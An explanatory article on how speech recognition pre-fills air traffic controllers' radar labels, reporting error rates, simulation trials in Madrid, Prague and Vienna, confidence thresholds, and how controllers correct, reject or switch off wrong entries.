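# How air traffic controllers correct, reject and switch off speech recognition entries

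## What does speech recognition write on the controller's screen, and how does it go wrong?

Air traffic controllers tell crews by radio to climb, turn or slow down, and the crews read the instructions back. Automatic speech recognition is software that turns such speech into text and data. European research groups have tested using it to fill in the controller's display for more than a decade. The controller says "descend flight level two hundred" (roughly 20,000 feet), and the figure 200 appears beside the aircraft's symbol on the radar screen without anyone typing it. Sometimes the software leaves an instruction out, gets the figure wrong or puts it beside the wrong aircraft. The display therefore has to let the controller notice mistakes, correct or discard them, and turn the function off.

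### Why controllers type what they have just said

When a controller gives a pilot an instruction by radio, the controller's computer does not record it. Radar shows the aircraft's position and its transponder reports its altitude, but the system still lacks the altitude the controller has just assigned. Controllers used to write this on a paper strip, one for each flight. Modern systems use electronic flight strips or cells in the radar label, the block of text beside the aircraft's symbol. *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026) explains that controllers using voice radio must enter the relevant content of each exchange into their electronic systems by hand. They can instead send text messages over a data link, mainly to en-route traffic, where a short delay matters little.

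Entering a command by hand is slower than saying it. To enter one command by hand in a 2022 simulation of Vienna approach, Austrian controllers clicked one of nine cells in a label and picked a value from the menu that opened. They had to do this three times for an instruction to descend, turn and slow down.

Other software also uses the entries. Monitoring aids compare an aircraft's flight with the command in its label and warn the controller when the two disagree. Other tools predict each aircraft's path and look for conflicts. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) mentions both among the systems that speech recognition could supply with data. These tools lack the controller's intention if a cell is empty, and use an incorrect one if the entry is wrong.

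### From sound to label cell

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues illustrate the process with the sentence "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". "Lufthansa two seven victor" is the callsign, the name the controller uses to address the aircraft.

The software first has to find where the transmission begins and ends. Controllers press a switch to talk, and that signal marks both points if the software has access to it. Otherwise it must infer them from silence. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, give the example of a controller who pauses after "taxi" in "lufthansa one alfa taxi november november eight". The software cuts the sentence in two, so the first part has the callsign and an incomplete instruction, and the second has the taxi route without a callsign. In simulation recordings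 from Frankfurt, 2.9% of 8,849 transmissions were cut this way. A repair routine rejoined 219 of the 259 broken transmissions, and most of the remaining 40 had been cut inside the callsign.

A speech-to-text engine then converts the sound into words and keeps revising them while the controller talks. When the controller says the callsign first, the software can identify the aircraft before the controller finishes the instruction.

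The next component extracts the meaning of the Lufthansa sentence as a structured command, DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL, which consists of a callsign, a type, a value and a unit. European air traffic organisations have agreed on a common format for these commands, so that different wordings of the same instruction give the same result. The software also tests whether each command makes sense. A QNH command, which gives pilots the air pressure for setting their altimeters, needs a four-digit value, and a new radio frequency has to be one of those configured for the area. If a command fails its test, the software releases its words, which may belong to another command. Finally, the software checks the whole transmission. If two commands contradict each other, such as a left turn and a right turn for the same aircraft, it removes the less probable one.

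Finally, the display writes 200 into the assigned flight level cell of DLH27V's label, in a colour that marks it as a proposal. This is called pre-filling, and the controller can accept, correct or reject the entry.

### How the list of aircraft helps, and where it misleads

Callsigns are hard to recognise from sound alone because they mix airline names, digits and letters, and speakers shorten them. But a controller normally addresses only aircraft that are in the airspace or about to enter it, so surveillance data and flight plans can supply a list of likely callsigns. In the recordings that Helmke and colleagues analysed, this list held on average 9 callsigns for the Frankfurt apron, 21 for Vienna approach and 51 for the London area.

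If the engine recognises only "lufthansa two seven" and misses the last word, the software can restore the full callsign as long as DLH27V is the only Lufthansa flight on the list whose number starts with 27. Of the design choices Helmke and colleagues compared, access to this list made the largest difference. It raised the share of correctly recognised commands by more than 20 percentage points.

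The list helps less when it contains two similar callsigns. In one case from the data, the controller said "lufthansa four four six" and the engine produced "lufthansa four five six". No such flight was present, but DLH446 and DLH457 were, and each differed from the engine's output by one digit. To choose between them, the software used the previous transmission, five seconds earlier, which it had assigned to DLH457. It chose DLH457 again and so assigned the command to the wrong aircraft. The result doesn't look wrong by itself, because DLH457 was a real flight under the same controller.

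A list of callsigns can also be incomplete. The researchers had surveillance data but no flight plans for Icelandic en-route airspace, and every flight with the callsign "arctic eagle" was missing from the list. In that data set, 5.5% of the callsigns that received a command were not on the list. Helmke and colleagues still found the method robust to missing callsigns and to lists of more than a hundred callsigns.

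### Three rates, and what they mean for 100 commands

To measure accuracy, researchers go through the recordings afterwards and write down every command that the controller actually gave. Call that number N. Three rates follow from it:

- The recognition rate is the number of commands recognised correctly, divided by N.
- The error rate is the number recognised wrongly, divided by N.
- The miss rate is the number for which the software produced nothing, divided by N.

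A command counts as correctly recognised only if its callsign, type, value, unit and any conditions are all right, so a correct flight level in the wrong aircraft's label is an error. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues calculate the miss rate, which they call "rejections", by subtracting the other two rates from 100%. This slightly underestimates the miss rate because the error count can include commands that nobody gave, which add to the errors but not to N.

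In the Vienna simulation, the software recognised 92.5% of the commands that belong in the label, got 2.4% wrong and missed the other 5.1%. About two-thirds of the failures were therefore commands that did not appear in the label.

Of every 100 commands, 94.9 produce a proposed entry, and 2.4 of those entries are wrong, or about one in forty. A controller who checks every entry will approve dozens of correct ones before finding a wrong one. The other five or so commands produce no entry to check, so the controller has to notice that a cell has not changed.

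These figures are good given the engine's word error rate of 3.1%. If word errors were independent, a nine-word sentence like the Lufthansa example would be transcribed correctly only about three times in four (0.969⁹ ≈ 0.75). The software does better than that on whole commands because not every word matters and because the callsign list and the checks on meaning correct some of the errors.

These figures also come from a simulator, and live traffic is likely to be harder. Helmke and colleagues tested the meaning-extraction step separately by feeding it perfect transcripts. It recognised 99.1% of commands from the Vienna simulation, but only 92.3% of those that London controllers had given in real operations and 92.2% of those from Iceland. About 8 in 100 of the live commands were therefore missing or wrong even with every word transcribed correctly. Controllers speak more loosely in live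 operations, and about a fifth of the words in the Icelandic transmissions contributed to no command, against 2.8% in the Vienna simulation.

### The kinds of failure

The table shows how each failure would look on the screen, using the Lufthansa sentence again. The examples are invented. The categories condense a list of hazards that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues drew up for a safety assessment.

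| Failure | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| Late output | 200 appears in the right cell, but only after the controller has turned to another aircraft or begun to type |
| Missed callsign | No label changes, because the software has a command and no aircraft to attach it to |
| Wrong callsign | 200 appears in the label of another flight, and DLH27V's label stays as it was |
| Missed command | The software identifies DLH27V but finds no instruction, so the old flight level remains |
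| Wrong type | 200 appears as a heading instead of a flight level |
| Wrong value | The flight level cell reads 220 |

A wrong callsign puts a false entry in one label and leaves the correct entry out of another. This was uncommon in the Vienna simulation, where the software got about one callsign in 165 wrong. Word order can also affect how quickly an entry appears. In a Spanish en-route simulation, information appeared after 0.9 seconds when the callsign came at the end of the transmission but took up to 3.0 seconds when it came at the beginning, which the controllers found too long.

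Some failures start with the controller, who may garble a callsign or phrase an instruction in a way the software cannot interpret. The screen does not show whether the controller or the software caused the failure.

The safety assessment calls for four controls in response. The controller can manually overwrite a proposed type or value, or fill a cell the software left empty. The controller can also reject a proposal by clicking a button. The label shows the command types and values so that the controller can compare the entry with the instruction just given. An off switch lets the controller return to entering everything by hand.

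### An early study of correction

Researchers were working on error correction long before the software was good enough for a control room. Karlsson (1990), in *The Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition into the Air Traffic Control System*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the technology of the day "barely adequate" but expected human factors to hold back its introduction more than the technology itself. Controllers in busy sectors already had as much work as they could handle, and they would refuse to use the software if they also had to keep finding and fixing its mistakes. They also could not make the corrections by voice alone, because the software might get those wrong too.

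Karlsson's solution was a program between the recogniser and the controller that compared each callsign with the aircraft then in the sector and substituted the closest match if there was no exact one. It also applied simple rules about flight, for instance that only an aircraft already in the air can receive a turn. The program highlighted its substitutions, and when it found no good candidate it left the original words blinking. The controller could click on a callsign or value to retype it, or double-click to open a menu with the likeliest alternatives at the top. A flag marked "X" cancelled a command. A new command stayed pending until the next one arrived and then counted as sent, so a controller who did nothing had in effect accepted it. However, a command that the program could not interpret held up the next one until the controller dealt with it.

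Karlsson collected real recognition errors from several runs, combined them into one script of 52 commands and typed it in at the keyboard. The program cut the share of wrong words from 7.8% to 2.9%. On a second pass through the same script, with the earlier corrections stored, the share fell to 1.4%, though repeating the script must account for some of that improvement. In a typical first pass, the program made 10 of 22 corrections by itself, 11 needed one mouse action and one needed two. The result shows that a program can use knowledge of the traffic to repair many errors, and that correcting the rest need not take much clicking. No controllers took part, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the program would serve them at work.

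Karlsson also found a trade-off between gaps and false entries. The recogniser discarded a whole phrase whenever its match was too poor. In early tests it got only 76% of words right, even after a microphone adjustment, and nearly all the losses were discarded phrases. A more lenient threshold raised the figure to 99.5%, with two wrong words out of 429. Karlsson warned that continuing to loosen the threshold would eventually let through more mistakes. The software that Helmke and colleagues describe has a comparable setting.

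### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Much of the current news about speech recognition in air traffic control concerns uses other than radar labels. One established use is in training simulators, where the software recognises a trainee's instructions and can replace the people who normally play the pilots. Halldale Group's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation* reports that the company UFA is releasing a new version of its voice product for this market, with added AI features. Karlsson predicted in 1990 that training would come before live operations, because in a simulator a recognition error can pass as a mistake by the pretend pilot.

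Speech recognition can also transcribe radio traffic after the event. Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 air traffic control facilities in the United States and abroad, plans to make its radio traffic searchable with an AI model from the aircraft maker Archer Aviation (Ryan, *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*, 1 December 2026). Staff would use the transcripts to investigate incidents, review quality and design training exercises. The companies have given no date. A mistake in one of these transcripts does not put a false flight level in front of a working controller, and an investigator who doubts a transcript can replay the recording.

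Live label entry has moved more slowly. In 2023 Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues wrote that industry had not yet deployed it, partly because European rules require a safety assessment before any new technology enters a control room. *Speech-to-Text Tools Ease Controller Workload*, a page from the European Union's air traffic research partnership, SESAR JU, lists speech recognition for controllers as a finished research product at technology readiness level 6 out of 9. Level 6 means the technology has been demonstrated in realistic conditions but is not yet in operational service. *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, June 2025) describes the technology as "about to enter operations".

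The most recent account, Ohneiser's thesis published in April 2026, is more reserved. Ohneiser writes that speech recognition and similar technologies "can hardly be found" at controllers' working positions, and that the first systems have gone into control centres "at least for data recording". Ohneiser considers the prototypes ready for operational use. The thesis went to its examiners in December 2024, so it may not cover anything control centres have introduced since.

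## What should the display show, and when should it show nothing?

A controller can check only what is on the screen, so designers have to decide how much of each command to display. They also have to decide how to handle output that is only probably right, because a wrong entry is usually worse for the controller than an empty cell.

### A value needs its type

The number 200 could be a flight level, a heading in degrees or a speed in knots. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance* (Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a wrong command type with a left turn to heading 200 recognized in place of a reduction to 200 knots. If the display showed only "200" beside the aircraft, a controller who had given the speed instruction would see the expected number and miss the error.

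Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues require the display to show the type as well as the value. The label in the Vienna simulation did this with separate cells for altitude, heading, speed and so on. If the controller told a crew to descend to flight level 120 at 1,000 feet per minute or more and to turn to heading 110, three cells changed. This layout saves space, but the controller has to notice both which cell has changed and the number in it.

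The Vienna label also showed what a new command replaced. An aircraft cannot fly a fixed heading and fly towards a waypoint (a named point on its route) at the same time, so when the software recognised a heading, a dashed line replaced the old waypoint. A falsely recognised heading would change two cells, giving the controller a second chance to notice the error.

Some commands have no value to display. In simulations by Kleinert and colleagues, when a controller took over a flight from the previous sector or handed it to the next one, only the colour of the callsign on the label changed. The controller then had some time to reject the change before the flight passed to the next working position.

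### Turn directions that the controllers could not see

Kleinert and colleagues tested label entry in 2019 with four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna, at a facility of the manufacturer Thales near Paris. The software used a commercial speech engine with a standard British English language pack, although the controllers had Czech and Austrian accents. When a controller told a crew to turn left or right to a heading, the label showed the heading but left out the direction, which the engine often got wrong.

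The direction of a turn can matter a lot. An aircraft on heading 090 can reach heading 200 by turning right through 110 degrees or left through 250. In the trial, both commands would have put the same three digits in the same cell, so the controller had no way to see or correct a wrong direction.

The researchers found the problem because they scored the software twice. During the runs, an air traffic expert watched the display and tallied on paper the commands that appeared correctly. Afterwards the researchers transcribed the recordings and counted a command as correct only if the callsign, type, value and direction all matched. The expert's scores were much higher, partly because the directions were hidden. The expert also considered only commands that belonged in the label and could not replay a transmission, so the gap does not measure how many directions were wrong.

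A wrong turn direction in the data can cause errors in other software that uses the stored command. It does not turn the aircraft the wrong way, because the crew has heard the real instruction on the radio. Designers can avoid the software errors by displaying the direction or by leaving it out of the data the system passes on.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) offers a way to decide which parts of a command matter. It gives each type of ground instruction a risk level of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.2 and a list of critical parts. A taxi instruction has the highest risk level and five critical parts: the callsign, taxiway, boundary, runway and a qualifier. The software's score for an instruction is the risk level multiplied by the weighted share of critical parts it got right. If all five parts had equal weight, a taxi instruction with only the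 qualifier wrong would score 0.8 out of 1.0, while a perfectly understood greeting would score 0.2. The method evaluates software, but the same lists could help label designers decide what to show, because the controller needs to see any part whose error would matter.

### The Madrid trial, where only complete callsigns counted

Highlighting the aircraft whose crew is speaking is a simpler use of speech recognition than filling in the aircraft's label. When a crew first calls a controller, the controller has to find that aircraft on the screen by its callsign, and a highlight can shorten the search. The Spanish air navigation service ENAIRE tested this in November 2021 with the research centre CRIDA and the manufacturer Indra. *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position* (García, Albarrán and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial.

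Two ENAIRE controllers with over ten years of experience took part. They worked on simulated en-route airspace around Madrid, in a night-time arrangement where one person does both the executive and planning controllers' jobs. The team did one baseline run and two supported runs on each of two days. The traffic came from a real day in July 2019, with altered callsigns and times, and ranged from medium to high. In one of the two exercises, a single controller started with all the airspace, a supervisor split it between the two controllers as traffic grew, and one of them took it all back at the end.

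The software processed both sides of the radio conversation. When it recognised a callsign, a white circle flashed around the aircraft's radar symbol for five seconds. Up to five aircraft could have a circle at once. A separate window listed each of the controller's commands in the standard format, with its callsign and time. If the software had not found a callsign, the window showed "NO_IND" instead, but the controller could still read the transcribed words. Controllers could sort and browse this list but could not edit it, and nothing from it went into the radar labels. The trial therefore tested what to show but did not include correction or rejection.

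The designers preferred no highlight to a wrong one, because a wrong highlight could mislead the controller and in the worst case contribute to an accident. The software highlighted an aircraft only if it had transcribed every letter and digit of the callsign and found the whole callsign on the list of flights for the sector. Controllers and crews may shorten a callsign after the first contact if there is no risk of confusion, but the software showed nothing for shortened callsigns.

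The researchers also ran the software on 449 recordings of real radio traffic from 2019. The table shows how many callsigns it recognised, with counts from the reprint edited by Helmke and Ohneiser (2024), *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*.

| Speaker | Simulation | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 721 of 859 (84%) | 127 of 143 (89%) |
| Flight crews, all calls | 457 of 687 (67%) | 77 of 158 (49%) |
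| Flight crews, first calls and requests only | no separate count | 38 of 65 (58%) |

García and colleagues report 87% for controllers in the real recordings, although their counts work out to 89%. The software did worse with real crews than with simulation pilots, who all had Spanish accents and a clean audio signal. The real crews flew for 29 airlines from 18 countries, and their radio signal varied in quality.

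The software highlighted no wrong aircraft among the 1,178 callsigns it recognised in the simulation, and none of the 204 it recognised in the real recordings were wrong. This is good evidence that the rule works, but at the 95% confidence level the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.25% in the simulation and about 1.5% in the real recordings.

The software missed some callsigns much more often than others. In the real recordings it recognised all 11 callsigns spoken by Iberia crews, 11 of 23 from Ryanair and none of the 6 from Aegean Airlines. In the simulation it transcribed "triple seven" as 37 in 84% of cases. When it missed the airline's name, it sometimes built a false callsign from other letters and digits in the sentence, but the check against the flight list kept these off the screen.

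### What the two controllers thought of it

In this Spanish simulation, callsigns at the beginning of a transmission took up to 3.0 seconds to appear, compared with 0.9 seconds for those at the end. The longer figure includes the time it takes to say the callsign. Crews put their callsign at the end of a readback but usually near the beginning of a first call, so the highlight was slowest for first calls, when the controller has to search for the aircraft.

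On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, the average score fell from 9.1 out of 20 in the baseline runs to 7.9 in the supported runs. On SASHA, a situational awareness questionnaire, it rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6. Both scores improved, but they come from two people who knew which runs had the new software, and García and colleagues report no significance test. The scores also apply to the whole interface. The team could switch the circles and the command window on and off separately, but the published scores only compare runs with and without speech recognition.

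Of the separate features, the controllers liked the highlighting of crews' calls best. They did not see the highlighting of their own calls as a safety tool, and García and colleagues rejected their own hypothesis that it would increase safety. The controllers thought it would mainly help someone else following the traffic, such as a trainee or a colleague about to take over the position. They also asked for a different highlight for each side of the conversation, because the same white circle marked both an aircraft that was calling and one the controller was addressing.

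The controllers disagreed with the designers' rule and said they would accept an occasional false highlight if the software recognised more callsigns. However, they had seen no false highlights in the trial, so they were judging the harm without having experienced it. The highlight was also just a circle that disappeared after five seconds. A false flight level in a label can stay there much longer, and the controllers might have been stricter about that.

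The Vienna simulation used a less strict rule. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that its designers aimed to recognise more than 97% of callsigns and keep the error rate below 1%. The software, airspace and speakers all differed from those in Madrid, so comparing the two does not show how much of the improvement came from the rule. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that no system can have both a useful recognition rate and an error rate of zero, and would let controllers choose between the two approaches.

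### Hiding a doubtful entry or colouring it

Speech recognition software usually gives each result a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the result is more likely to be right. Designers can use it to hide any result below a threshold. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues require the system to treat a callsign as not recognised if its score is too low. Kleinert and colleagues used a plausibility check for a similar purpose. Their software predicted which commands were possible for each aircraft, and if a descent to flight level 70 was not among them, the controller never saw it. In the Prague runs this cut the error rate to about a third.

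Hiding values makes an empty cell ambiguous. In the 2019 simulations the software did not start processing until the controller released the microphone switch, so entries appeared late. Controllers often assumed that the software had missed the command and began to enter it by hand, and the value appeared before they had finished. A firm time limit would help. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues require output within two seconds of the end of the transmission in 99.9% of cases. A controller who could rely on that would know after two seconds that an empty cell needs a manual entry.

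The alternative to hiding a doubtful entry is to show it in a different colour. The Vienna display showed every proposal in purple, however certain, so the colour did not distinguish doubtful entries. Neither the Madrid trial nor the 2019 simulations compared hiding with colouring, so the best evidence comes from people correcting ordinary dictated text.

Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, asked 16 people to dictate short paragraphs and click on every recognition mistake. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. Each click corrected the word automatically, so the experiment measured only how well people found mistakes. The underlining made no significant difference overall. People found 84% of the mistakes with it and 81% without it, and they were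 no faster with it.

The result looks different when the mistakes are divided by confidence score. People found 92% of the low-confidence mistakes when the software underlined them, against 81% in plain text. They found 71% of the high-confidence mistakes, which the software did not visibly underline, against 82% in plain text. This second difference was not statistically significant, but it fits with people relying on the underlining and checking the other words less carefully.

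If both differences are real, marking helps only when the software marks more than half of the mistakes. Each marked mistake is 11 percentage points more likely to be found and each unmarked one is 11 points less likely, so the gain and the loss cancel out when exactly half are marked.

Current software is close to that limit. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine modern speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, low confidence scores flagged 36% to 64% of the wrong words, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the correct text to pick the best threshold for each transcript.

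Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 people correct German transcripts while the audio played. The participants removed 47% of the errors when the software marked no words, 48% when it marked a moderate number and 45% when it marked many more. Of the 16 who commented on the marking, ten called it irritating and seven said they had ignored it after a while.

This may not fully apply to radar labels. A label has a few short values, while a transcript has hundreds of words, and air traffic software can use the flight list and its knowledge of possible commands as well as the audio. Its scores may therefore be a better guide to mistakes. The risk that people check unmarked entries less carefully probably still applies, and it is more serious in a label because wrong entries are rare and the controller has other things to look at.

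Vertanen and Kristensson also used underlined gaps to mark places where the software might have missed a word, with wider gaps where a missing word was more likely. Air traffic control software could similarly mark a radar label as incomplete when it has identified the aircraft and detected an instruction that it cannot interpret. This would draw attention to the missed command without proposing a value.

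### When an entry is worth showing

Whether to show or hide an entry depends on how likely it is to be right and how good or bad each outcome would be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out the general method. Its example is LookOut, a program that reads an e-mail and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. LookOut compares the expected value of opening the calendar with that of doing nothing. It should act when the probability is above the point where the two values are equal.

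The same method works for a label entry. Let p be the probability that the entry is right, and measure the costs in seconds of the controller's time:

- v is the cost of checking an entry that turns out to be right.
- m is the cost of entering the command by hand when the display shows nothing.
- w is the cost of a wrong entry, including noticing it, removing it and entering the right value.

Showing the entry costs v with probability p and w with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is pv + (1 − p)w. Hiding it always costs m. Showing is cheaper when

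pv + (1 − p)w < m,

which rearranges to

p > (w − m) / (w − v).

This assumes that checking an entry is quicker than making it by hand, and that repairing a wrong entry takes longer than either. Kleinert and colleagues support the second assumption. Among the failures in their simulations, they ranked a missing command as the least disruptive to the controller's work, and they concluded that recognizing nothing is better than recognizing a command wrongly.

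In an invented example, checking a correct entry takes 1 second, making the entry by hand takes 4 seconds and repairing a wrong one takes 10 seconds. The threshold is (10 − 4) / (10 − 1), or 0.67, so the display should show any entry that is more than about two-thirds likely to be right. If a wrong entry takes up 40 seconds instead, the threshold rises to 36/39, or 0.92. For an entry with an 80% chance of being right, the expected time if it is shown is 2.8 seconds in the first case and 8.8 in the second, compared with 4 seconds if it is hidden, so the display should show it only in the first case.

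The value of w is as high as 40 seconds because it has to cover the mistakes that nobody fixes as well as the time spent fixing the others. Suppose the controller notices nine wrong entries out of ten and spends 10 seconds correcting each. If the tenth goes unnoticed and its consequences are as bad as losing 310 seconds, the average is 40 seconds. That average depends mostly on the 310, which is a judgement about safety and can't be timed. The value of m also has to include a judgement of this kind, because a controller who sees an empty cell may forget to fill it.

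The formula also helps explain the disagreement in Madrid. The designers feared that a false highlight could contribute to an accident, which makes w very large and pushes the threshold towards 1. The controllers seem to have thought of a false highlight as a brief distraction, which makes w small and justifies a much lower threshold. To settle this, the two sides would need evidence about what controllers do after a false highlight, rather than more data on recognition rates.

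A single threshold for all commands is also hard to justify. In the work on ground instructions, a taxi instruction has five times the risk level of a greeting. A similar scale for label entries would set a higher threshold for a flight level than for a harmless entry. The threshold also depends on how long manual entry takes. If entering a value took 2 seconds instead of 4, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.67 to 0.89, because hiding the entry would take up less of the controller's time.

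### Scores that match real accuracy

The calculation works only if p is a true probability, so that about nine in ten entries with a score of 0.9 are right. Engineers call such scores calibrated. If the software gives a score of 0.95 to entries that are right only 80% of the time, a display with a threshold of 0.92 will show them all. In the example with a 40-second repair, each of these entries will take the controller, on average, more than twice as much time as an empty cell.

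Kuhn and colleagues note that modern speech recognisers tend to be overconfident. Their confidence scores also aren't comparable between products. The threshold that best separated right from wrong words averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another. A control centre therefore cannot copy a threshold from another system. It has to collect its own recordings, group the recognised commands by score and count how many in each group were right. It should check whole commands rather than single words, since a high score for each word does not guarantee that the callsign, type and value are all correct. The recordings should come from live traffic, because scores adjusted in a simulator can become unreliable when the speech changes.

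Even calibrated scores may be of little use. If 97.5% of all entries are right and every entry has a score of 0.975, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the controller cannot use them to decide which entries to doubt. Wrong entries must also score clearly lower than right ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that the scores of correct and incorrect words overlapped so much that a low threshold missed most of the errors and a high one flagged many correct words.

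When the score for a full entry is too low, the display can still show part of it. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut cannot work out the day and time of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the right week and leaves the rest to the user. Similarly, if the callsign scores high but the value scores low, a radar display could highlight the aircraft and leave the cell empty. The callsign is often available early. In *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Shetty, Helmke and colleagues recognised callsigns within a second after they were spoken, and got 93.8% right in recordings of controllers and pilots from the London area. The controller would still have to enter the value by hand, but would know which label needed it.

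## What does it take to correct or reject a wrong entry?

When the software misses a command or gets one wrong, the controller has to correct the label by hand. Sometimes this takes no more work than an ordinary manual entry. At worst, the controller has to find and change two labels in different parts of the screen.

### Filling, changing and discarding

When the software misses a command, the controller has to notice that the label has not changed, open the right cell and pick the value. These are the same steps as without speech recognition, except that the controller must first wait long enough to be sure that no entry is coming. The cell often still shows an earlier value, which looks like a valid entry. For example, if the controller cleared DLH27V to flight level 240 some minutes ago and the software misses the new clearance to 200, the cell still shows 240.

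To change a value, the controller replaces a wrong figure that is in the right cell of the right label. This takes the same mouse work as filling a gap, because the new figure overwrites the wrong one. To notice the error, the controller only has to compare the figure with the instruction.

Discarding means removing an entry that should not be there. One click is enough if the display then restores the previous value. If the proposed entry has erased that value, the controller has to remember it and enter it again.

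*Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for simulation pilots, who listen to the controller and enter the instructions into the simulator so that the aircraft follow them. The software fills in a command line on the aircraft's electronic strip, for example with a new radio frequency. A green tick accepts everything on the line, a red cross clears it, and a yellow button opens it for editing, so that the user can change a single digit.

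Editing saves typing, but free text allows new mistakes, such as F in place of FLL before a flight level. The researchers had to count these syntax errors separately. A menu of valid values, like the one in the Vienna label, avoids these errors.

### Five failures, from least to most disruptive

Kleinert and colleagues ranked the failures they found in their 2019 simulations by how much each disrupts the controller's work. The table lists the least disruptive first.

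| Failure | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| The software recognises nothing | Enter the whole command, as without speech recognition |
| It highlights the wrong callsign but shows no command | Disregard the highlight and enter the whole command |
| It shows a wrong value, such as flight level 210 for 200 | Spot the wrong figure and change it |
| It shows a wrong type, such as heading 200 for a speed of 200 knots | Delete the entry and make the right one in another cell |
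| It puts the command in the wrong aircraft's label | Delete the entry, find the right aircraft and enter the command there |

In the last three cases, the controller may also fail to notice the mistake. The researchers ordered the cases by their own judgement and give no times for each case. The order combines the work of repairing a mistake with the chance of overlooking it, but a mistake that is easier to repair can be harder to notice. For example, a wrong value is easier to repair than a wrong type, but 210 in a cell where the controller expects 200 may be harder to spot than a new heading when the controller has just given a speed.

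A command in the wrong label takes the most steps. Suppose that DLH446 and DLH457 are both descending and the controller clears DLH446 to flight level 120. The software confuses the callsigns and writes 120 in the label of DLH457, which has a clearance to 160. The controller then has to:

1. notice that 120 has appeared beside DLH457
2. discard it and make sure that the cell goes back to 160
3. find DLH446 on the screen
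4. enter 120 there by hand.

The first step is probably the hardest, because the controller has just spoken to DLH446 and is likely to be looking at its label, where nothing has happened. A controller who thinks the system missed the command, which would look the same, will enter 120 for DLH446 and move on, leaving the false 120 in the other label.

A callsign highlight on the wrong aircraft may draw the controller's eye to DLH457 in time to catch the false entry. If no command follows, the highlight is a nuisance, which is why it ranks second in the table.

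### The trial with Prague and Vienna controllers

The controllers in the 2019 simulations had a lot to correct. The researchers asked them to correct every wrong value by hand, though they did not have to confirm correct entries. Each of the six controllers did a training run, two baseline runs and two supported runs. One run in each pair had medium traffic and the other had heavy traffic. The Prague runs had 24 or 30 flights an hour on a single runway, and one controller handled both arrivals and departures. In the Vienna runs, one controller did the work of four positions, with the traffic adjusted to keep the workload manageable.

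The commercial recogniser, which its maker Nuance sold mainly for dictation, recognised between 31% and 82% of commands, depending on the controller. The target was more than 85%. An earlier project had reached 91.7% for Prague and 85.2% for Vienna with models trained on Czech and Austrian accents. Ohneiser concludes from the 2019 trial that commercial off-the-shelf engines are not feasible for air traffic control. The trial does not support so broad a conclusion, because the researchers tested only one such engine and did not adapt it to the speakers' accents.

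In the eight supported Prague runs, the controllers gave 1,461 commands of the types that the system had to recognise. This is about 183 per 45-minute run, or one every 15 seconds. At a recognition rate of 82%, about 33 commands per run would need a manual entry or a correction, and at 31%, about 126 would.

Kleinert and colleagues found that correcting wrong commands took too much of the controllers' capacity, even in medium traffic. The number of manual entries can't explain this, because the controllers entered every command by hand in the baseline runs. The extra burden probably came from checking the labels, waiting for output and undoing wrong entries, none of which the baseline runs required.

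The researchers judged the system against a list of criteria, using measurements and questionnaires completed by the controllers. The interface met its criteria. It supported the controllers in their tasks and helped them detect possible system errors, and their trust in the system was acceptable. The system as a whole failed the criteria for acceptance, timeliness and number of errors. In the Vienna runs, the controllers themselves also made too many severe errors. An adequate correction interface evidently did not make up for poor recognition. The trial tested only one interface, so it is unclear how much a better one would have helped.

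Controllers can avoid some corrections by speaking more carefully. Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, in *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, describe three later trials with airport tower controllers. In the trial in Braunschweig, Germany, the software recognised 94.2% of callsigns in the supported runs and 89.1% in the baseline runs, where it processed the speech but controllers did not see the output. Two controllers said they had kept closer to standard phraseology when the software was helping them. Kleinert and colleagues also expected controllers to adapt slightly, but only once the software was good enough to make the effort worthwhile.

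### What the plausibility check removed

In the 2019 trial, the software predicted which commands were possible and updated these predictions every ten seconds from radar data, flight plans and weather information. The plausibility check hid recognized commands that did not match the predictions. This cut the error rate from between 14.7% and 22.6% to between 4.8% and 6.6%, still well above the researchers' limit of 2.5%.

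The error rate is the percentage of spoken commands that the software gets wrong. It can understate how often a displayed entry is wrong, because some commands produce no entry. For example, if the software gets 5% of commands wrong and 82% right, about one displayed entry in 17 is wrong. If it still gets 5% wrong but only 31% right, about one in seven is wrong.

The check also hid correct entries when a controller gave a command that the software had not predicted. In Prague the effect was negligible, because the predictions left out only two of the 1,461 commands. In Vienna it lowered the recognition rate considerably. For Prague, the researchers could reuse a prediction model from an earlier project, whose recordings often included one controller working the combined position. The combined Vienna position does not exist in real operations, so they had to train a new model on 3,400 commands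 from preliminary trials.

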